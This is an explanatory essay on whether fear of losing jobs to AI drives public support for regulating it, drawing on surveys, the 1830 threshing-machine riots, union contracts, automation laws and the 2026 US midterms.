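Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask people whether they feared for their jobs, but several of their results suggest that such fear is not the main source of support for regulation. Before the questions about AI at work, participants read that AI could replace many jobs in places such as call centres, warehouses and accounting. They read about surveillance before the questions on policing, and about weapons that operate with little human oversight before those on war. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas,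 at 12.1 points for work, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for war.

Occupation made no significant difference to general support for regulation either. Ratings from professionals and managers, skilled non-manual workers, manual workers and people outside the labour force were within a tenth of a point of each other after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and attitudes. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about losing jobs to AI is widespread and not confined to certain occupations. Their result fits equally well with the idea that such concern has little to do with support for regulation. It is unlikely that people want rules mainly to protect their own jobs, since those outside the labour force wanted them about as much. However, the categories are broad, and professionals include both programmers, who have reason to worry about AI, and surgeons, who have much less.

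People over 65 rated the need for regulation 0.6 points higher than those under 35, although few people over 65 have a job to lose. That pattern may not hold in the United States now. In the AP-NORC poll nine months later, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over.

Perceived risk to human society did predict support for regulation. After the same adjustments, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw the opposite. But the plain correlation between perceived risk and support was only 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in support. The correlation is low partly because the relationship is not a straight line. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation least, while those who saw it as more of an opportunity supported it somewhat more. Some people in the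 middle may have ticked 4 for everything, which would also lower that group's average support.

### What worries people most

It is hard to tell how much job fears matter to people who want AI rules, because polls usually ask what worries people about AI, not their main reason for wanting rules, and many questions let respondents express concern about every issue. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. At least about six in ten must therefore have rated both highly, and the poll cannot show which matters more to them.

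Some people worry both about losing work to AI and about AI harming people. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was lost jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He then brought up the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

A poll by the news organisation Politico made people choose their main concern. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. The poll also asked about building data centres, which use a lot of electricity, and that may have made people think of power bills. This leaves only 26% for all other answers, including privacy, misinformation and loss of control, so the poll is a poor guide to how worry about job loss compares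 with worry about those issues.

In 2021, Pew Research Center first asked Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words, which avoids the problem of a list that leaves things out. Lost jobs were the most common answer, named by about a fifth, according to Pew's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*. Somewhat fewer named surveillance, hacking and loss of privacy. Only 37% of adults were more concerned than excited, so those who named jobs were about 7% of all adults. The survey took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and the order may well have changed since.

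Separate questions about each danger suggest that worry about human survival now rivals worry about jobs. Roser reports that in September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That is about the same as the 71% who told Pew in June that AI would reduce the number of jobs. The comparison is rough because Pew asked for a prediction, while people can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely.

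### Fear for oneself and fear for the country

People can support AI regulation to protect their own pay or because they think AI will damage the country. A government guarantee for threatened occupations might satisfy those who want to protect their pay, but it would do little for a retired teacher who fears mass unemployment.

Two teams have set out to compare these motives directly. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that both probably shape people's views. Grant, Green and Evans, in *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, designed surveys for Britain and for the United States, where the state has intervened less in the economy. They ask how exposure to AI at work affects the rules people want, compared with worry about the national economy, the labour market and democracy. They have presented the study at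 a conference but do not appear to have published the results.

Earlier experiments suggest that concern for the country matters more than concern about one's own job. When Americans, Germans and Italians read a politician's gloomy speech about AI and jobs, more of them wanted politicians to act, but their estimates of their own risk stayed the same.

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed 3,500 people in each of five EU countries in March and April 2023. They asked about six policies, such as giving trade unions more say over new technology at work. Some participants read only the policy. Others also read an argument that it could protect threatened workers, an argument that it could hurt the economy or raise prices, or both arguments. The argument about workers raised support slightly, but the economic argument lowered it by more, and support also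 fell when people read both.

This suggests that people think of the whole economy when they judge such rules. It does not show that fear for the country's jobs makes people want more rules, because the national argument in this experiment was always against the rules. For some policies, that argument was also about prices, which affect people's own finances.

Kuo and Gallego also found that people whose occupations were at risk by researchers' measures were no more in favour of regulation than anyone else. They found partial evidence that people who felt at risk themselves were more in favour. So a claims handler whose occupation scores as high-risk, but who has never thought about automation, probably has much the same views on regulating it as a nurse, whose occupation scores lower.

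### Which rules the fear makes people want

In 2024 the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. Among those who gave an estimate, about 35% thought it likely or very likely. This share was about the same at every level of education, as in the OECD's 2022 survey. It varied far more between countries. More than half of respondents in Turkey and South Korea expected AI to take over their jobs, compared with about a fifth in Austria and Estonia.

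Respondents also said which measures they supported for dealing with the effects of new technology on work. The figures below are adjusted for education, income, contract type, sex and age.

| Measure | Support among people who expect AI to take over their job | Support among others |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on robots | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Retraining for adults | about 53% | over 60% |
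| Higher unemployment benefits | nearly half | nearly half |

Retraining is the only one of the four policies that a clear majority of both groups supports, and the only one that frightened people support less than others do. They may doubt that a course will help them in time. Fear makes the most difference to support for robot taxes, but even there its effect on total support is small. If 35% of people are afraid and 60% of them want the tax, compared with 47% of the rest, total support is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 47, or about 52%. If everyone had the views of the unafraid, it would be 47%. Fear for one's own job would then account for only 5 of the 52 points, even if it caused the whole difference between the two groups.

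People who thought that many welfare claimants did not deserve their benefits were more in favour of robot taxes and retraining, and less in favour of unemployment benefits and basic income. In countries that spend more on welfare, people who feared for their jobs were less keen to expand benefits than those elsewhere, but supported robot taxes just as much. Robot taxes seem to attract people who want to keep their jobs rather than live on benefits.

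"Regulation" can also mean rules that don't protect jobs. If a government required AI companies to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, Irene's employer could still replace her with software that had passed every test, and the tests might make the company more confident about buying it. Such a law might suit the 73% who are concerned about human survival, but it wouldn't help someone who wants regulation because of job losses.

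A limit on layoffs would help Irene directly but not her daughter, who has yet to be hired, and a firm that cannot easily dismiss staff may hire even fewer trainees. A tax on automation could help them both if it made the software more expensive than a trainee. Slowing AI down would delay the threat to both, along with any benefits, such as cheaper insurance or better medicines.

Voters who support one of these measures do not necessarily support the others. In Kuo and Gallego's study of six policies, people who supported union power over new technology also tended to support obstacles to machines that cut jobs and taxes on software that replaces workers. Views on Amazon and on platforms such as Uber formed a second group, and views on staff monitoring were separate from both. Someone who wants to rein in big technology companies may therefore have no strong opinion about taxing software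 that replaces workers.

In the seven-country experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was also 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs than among people with none of these. Yet people with higher incomes and more education agreed more that AI requires regulation. They seem to want regulation as much as anyone, but in a form that leaves more room for the technology.

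People are also less certain that governments should write the rules for AI at work than for its other uses. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people clearly preferred governments to technology firms as regulators of AI in policing and war, but not in the workplace, where the gap was 0.6 points. This need not mean that workers trust their employers, because the experiment offered the technology industry as the alternative to government and did not include unions. Young people in Britain, however, appear to want the state involved. Lomax (2026) reports in *AI job displacement risks civil unrest, UK study warns* that they called for tighter regulation, retraining and a levy on employers who replace workers with automation.

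### Whether distrust or unease explains both

People who fear losing their jobs to AI may support regulating it for reasons that have little to do with jobs. Someone who distrusts technology companies may both expect them to put her out of work and want the government to restrain them. Someone who is uneasy about AI may give gloomy answers to any question about it. In either case, a survey would find that people with job fears want more regulation, but easing those fears would not reduce their support for it.

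Distrust and pessimism about jobs are both common. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly. But the seven-country study gives little support to the idea that distrust of companies increases support for regulation. People who trusted technology companies saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.37) but were no less in favour of regulation. The correlation between trust and support was 0.04, and it would be negative if distrust were driving support. People who trusted the companies did have a weaker preference for government writing the rules.

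General unease about AI is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the same study, people who expected AI at work to affect them badly preferred safety rules more strongly, as job fears would predict. But so did people who expected to suffer from AI in policing or war, where their jobs were not at stake.

Party loyalty could have the same effect as unease. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. By then the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had rejected one. Some of the change may be due to differences in the pollsters' methods. But if the two parties' supporters did diverge that quickly, many were probably taking their views from politicians rather than from events at work.

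Some evidence suggests that fear of losing work to AI is more than general unease about the technology. The OECD's respondents who feared for their jobs did not want more of every policy. They were more supportive of robot taxes but less supportive of retraining. Unease and job fear have also changed differently over time. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026). In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers who feared that technology would make their job obsolete rose by seven points in the last year of that period. If unease were the only cause of job fear, the two should have risen together. The best evidence that a threat to people's work makes them want rules is still the 2025 experiment with videos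 of AI doing people's own tasks, but those videos could have made viewers more uneasy about AI as well as more afraid for their jobs.

Support for rules unrelated to employment could help show whether people want AI regulated because they fear losing their jobs or because AI makes them uneasy in general. Fear of losing a job should make people want taxes on automation or limits on layoffs but gives them no reason to want limits on military AI, whereas general unease should make them want all three. Lundgren and Tallberg already have most of the data for this test, because they asked the same people how AI at work would affect them and which rules they preferred for AI in war. They could check whether people who expect harm only at work are also more cautious about AI weapons.

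A panel survey would also help, if it asked the same workers every few months about their job fears, their trust in AI companies and their support for each kind of rule. If support for a robot tax rose more among workers who had become afraid since the last interview than among other workers, fear could be the cause. But if those workers had lost trust in the companies before they became afraid, distrust would be the better explanation.

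The most direct test of whether job fears increase support for AI regulation would reduce those fears without changing anything else. If a company signed an agreement that nobody would lose a job to software for five years, its staff would have less reason to fear for their jobs but the same reasons to distrust AI companies. Researchers could survey staff before and after such agreements and compare them with staff at similar firms that did not sign one. If support for robot taxes fell only at the firms that signed, job fears must have been part of the reason for that support.

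## Strikes, laws and campaigns against job-replacing technology

Few employers promise not to replace staff with software unless a union makes them. Yet most workers who fear for their jobs never join a campaign about it, and the economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. Suppose Irene is one of 400 claims handlers at a company. Joining a campaign against the claims software would cost her £200 in dues and lost evenings, and victory would be worth £5,000 to her. If her joining raises the chance of victory by one in a thousand, she can expect to gain only £5 for her £200. If all 400 handlers reason this way, nobody campaigns, although winning would be worth £2 million to them in total.

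A union can get round this problem by offering benefits only to members, such as legal help and strike pay. But its members also need to agree on who is to blame, and on a demand that this person or company could grant. Irene, for example, can negotiate with her employer but not with artificial intelligence in general.

### The threshing-machine riots

English farm labourers had always spent the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand, which brought in up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. The machines stood in barns, and everybody knew who owned them. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and more than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year.

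In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the 1830 riots. They searched 118,758 newspaper issues and a set of farm surveys for the machines, then matched those they found to 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% elsewhere. Since the parishes might have differed in other ways, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. They also had fewer riots in 1830, but not in earlier decades.

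By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against 0.4 in the simple comparison. The simple figure is too low because most machines went unrecorded. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had advertised one. But 6.5 looks too high, because the roughly 600 recorded machines would then account for 3,900 riots, and there were only about 3,000. Even the low end of the uncertainty range, about 3.2 riots per machine, would attribute nearly two thirds of the riots to the machines. The machines were probably an important cause, but the exact number deserves little weight.

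The machines were not a sufficient cause either. About three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot, and the machines had been spreading for twenty years before 1830, when the harvest was poor and news arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. The link between machines and riots was also about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, probably because labourers who could find factory work left instead of rioting. If the same holds for AI, slow hiring matters as much as layoffs, because people with fewer other jobs to move to are more likely to fight for the one they have.

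The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of them were not carried out. It is unclear whether the riots slowed the spread of the machines. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where riots took place, but the published version leaves out that claim.

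The riots may have had more effect on Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to extend the right to vote, and the Whig government called an election to get a safer majority. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards politicians who favoured reform. Local riots did not predict the results of the earlier election, held before most of the riots. The riots explain about half of the reformers' gains in Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate and all of them in others.

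Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalysed the study and traced its larger estimates to the assumption that riots had the same effect everywhere. He concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution influenced voters. The labourers gained little from the bill, which became the Great Reform Act of 1832. It raised the share of the English population who could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%, but farm labourers were not among the new voters.

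### Why people blame foreigners for what machines do

Modern workers often blame trade for losing jobs even when machines are the cause. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) had 5,685 Americans read a news story about a garment factory with 900 workers. Six randomly chosen groups read that the factory was about to close, each for a different reason, and a comparison group read about its plans for the year. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports.

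| Reason for the closure | Share who wanted to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No closure | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% (not significantly higher) |
| Automation and other new technology | 16% |
| Falling demand for the product | 17% |
| Production moving to France | 25% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a sentence on labour abuses | 30% |

Reading about automation increased support for a tariff on clothing, even though a tariff does nothing to stop a factory from automating. This may have been a reasonable choice, since none of the three options slowed the technology. The tariff was the only option for readers who wanted to keep the 900 jobs rather than compensate the workers. Most of the increase came from Donald Trump's supporters, among whom the share who wanted import limits was 8 points higher after the automation story, while the share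 among Hillary Clinton's supporters hardly changed. Only the story about bad management clearly increased support for financial help, perhaps because a tariff would have rewarded the managers too.

Voters rarely name technology as the country's most important problem. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey held around each presidential election, 3 of 3,650 answers to that question mentioned automation or technology. In the same survey, workers in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as easier to automate were more opposed to free trade agreements and wanted tighter limits on immigration. This pattern held even among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, who face little competition from imports, although other differences between the occupations could explain it.

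Two experiments in Mutz's (2021) *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* give firmer evidence that what people blame for job losses affects their political views. Changing whether people blamed trade or automation changed their support for trade, how negative they felt about the losses, and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back. Blaming trade for even a single lost job gave white Americans a stronger sense of national superiority. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc attribute the difference to who gains. When a factory moves abroad, foreign workers visibly get the jobs, whereas no such group benefits from automation. Gallego and Kurer point out that voters who blame the wrong cause end up supporting policies that don't fit the problem.

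Automation is an awkward subject for candidates. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people in ten countries saw excerpts from speeches by candidates who promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Some excerpts contained only the promise, some also attacked elites, and some attacked elites and appealed to the nation's ethnic majority. Support for protecting workers was lowest when the threat was technology. But workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked all three styles of speech, so a candidate doesn't need to attack foreigners to reach them.

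Before Canada's 2019 election, the Public Policy Forum, a think tank, found that fear of job loss was associated with populist and anti-immigrant views. It found no clear link between that fear and how people planned to vote, or which party they thought would manage technological change best.

AI may be easier to blame than the machines in these experiments, because a few well-known companies make it and their chief executives have publicly predicted that it will eliminate jobs. The inventor of the garment factory's machines was not widely known in 2018.

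### Agreements before and after the jobs go

Workers have the most power over a new technology while employers still need them. In 1974 the New York newspaper typesetters' union let publishers bring in computerised typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees. In London, Rupert Murdoch's company secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping with similar technology, and in January 1986 about 6,000 print workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and used the new plant to print its newspapers without them. The strike ended a year later, and the workers received redundancy payments but did not get their jobs back. The unions and employers also differed in other ways, so timing may not fully explain the different results.

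Hollywood's film and television writers began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release and before studios had replaced many of them with it. Their three-year contract did not ban AI, but it barred studios from counting AI's output as a writer's work or making writers use AI, and it required studios to tell writers when material they were given came from AI. Actors struck for 118 days and won a right to consent and payment when a studio uses a digital copy of them. Studios could still create wholly artificial performers if they gave the union notice and a chance to bargain.

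Pay and income from streaming were at least as important as AI in both strikes, so it is hard to judge from them how people will respond to AI. The contracts protect credit, pay and consent, but they don't require studios to make a given number of films, so a writer with all these protections can still be out of work.

American dockworkers got closer to protecting the jobs themselves. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 went on strike, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with a promised pay rise of 62% over six years, and kept negotiating over automation. The contract they approved in February 2025, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and ties new semi-automated equipment to guaranteed staffing. Dockworkers had unusual advantages, since a small number of employers needed every port open and ships cannot wait for long. If Irene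 and her colleagues went on strike, customers would wait longer for their settlements, and the company might finish testing the software sooner.

American video-game actors struck for almost a year before approving a contract in July 2025 that lets them withdraw consent for new uses of their digital copies during a strike. In Britain that December, more than 99% of voting members of the actors' union Equity said they would refuse digital scanning on set, on a turnout of about 75%. The vote had no legal force, but it showed producers how many members were likely to support a binding one.

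### Laws on reporting, staffing and taxes

A worker without a union has to rely on the law. Some of the measures so far only require employers to give information. Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation was a reason. In the first months, hundreds of employers filed notices and none ticked the box. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large employers and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor both layoffs caused by AI and posts they decide not to fill because of it. If the evidence on young workers is right, the count of unfilled posts would be more useful than the count of layoffs.

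Lawmakers have found it harder to tell private firms whom to employ. The Teamsters union campaigned for a California bill to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed it in 2023 and again in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. In December 2024, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law to stop state agencies from using automated systems to displace their own staff. That law restricted the government itself, so no company could threaten to move to another state.

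Taxes on automation have made even less progress, although they are popular in surveys. In February 2017 the European Parliament rejected a proposal for a robot tax to fund retraining. Later that year South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though companies still received the smaller tax break. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in an October 2025 report on AI and jobs.

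### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Two years after an election in which parties hardly mentioned AI, American candidates spent heavily on the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democratic campaigns spent about $60 million on advertisements about holding technology companies to account, across 136 races for Congress or governor. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies had run two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that $4 million of late spending would test voters' anxiety about AI in four closely fought House districts.

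Few of these advertisements seem to have been mainly about jobs. According to Tech Oversight, the most common ones tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti, a Democrat, reminded voters of companies from the state's industrial past that had "left us with their mess to clean up", as Garekar (2026) reported in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*. Voters there were angry about data centres and worried about electricity bills and jobs.

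The Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages before they pay to broadcast them, so 136 campaigns would not have chosen this message unless it worked. But the group campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, and an advertisement about electricity bills may work because voters worry about their bills rather than about AI.

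In a post-election poll about what had driven people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Yet on election day, voters sided with opponents of development in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. People in Buchanan's polling put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers as industries the Democrats should now crack down on.

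These results conflict less than they seem to. A voter choosing a member of Congress may care more about prices or the president than about AI, even if she has strong views on it, whereas a ballot on a data centre covers only that issue. Campaigns against data centres also have advantages that campaigns over jobs usually lack. A named company wants to build on a particular field, the neighbours already know each other, and the town can refuse. Someone who fears for her job may well vote against a data centre because it is the only part of AI she gets to vote on, but nobody has measured how many people did so. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that the voters he heard were not angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

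### The case against restrictions

Opponents of such measures argue that the warnings behind them are exaggerated, since there is still no sign of widespread displacement. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that economists' current models differ widely on which occupations and sectors are vulnerable, so a law based on one model could protect the wrong people. This uncertainty also gives some workers a reason to want protection early. After Wapping, the printers knew which jobs were going but had little bargaining power left.

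Critics also suspect that firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, since "we are becoming more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". The responses on New York's form are consistent with this. Executives have a reason to overstate AI's role on podcasts, and companies have a reason to leave the box empty on an official form, so we can't get the true number from either source. Often there may be no true number, because layoffs can have several causes. If Irene's company merges with a rival, loses customers and installs the software in the same year, its managers could honestly give any of the three as the cause.

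The most serious objection to restrictions is that they make a country poorer. Suppose the software replaces all 400 handlers, each paid £22,500 a year, and costs £3 million a year to run. The company saves £9 million a year in wages, or £6 million after paying for the software, and competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers. If all the handlers find other work at £18,000, they lose £1.8 million a year. Customers and handlers together are then £4.2 million a year better off, so a law that delayed the software by five years would cost the country £21 million.

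If none of them finds work, they lose the full £9 million and the software leaves the country £3 million a year worse off. The country breaks even when about 42% of them are working again. So the cost of slowing a technology depends mostly on how quickly the people it replaces find other jobs and how much cheaper the machine is than they were. A law that delays all such software will delay some that would have made the country much richer and some that would barely have paid for itself.

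Economists who oppose restrictions usually recommend allowing the technology and compensating the people who lose from it. In the good case, customers could cover the handlers' full £1.8 million loss and still keep £4.2 million. But someone has to collect that money and pass it on. Threshing machines raised landowners' profits and cut labourers' share of the income from the land, and the labourers had no vote they could use to seek compensation.
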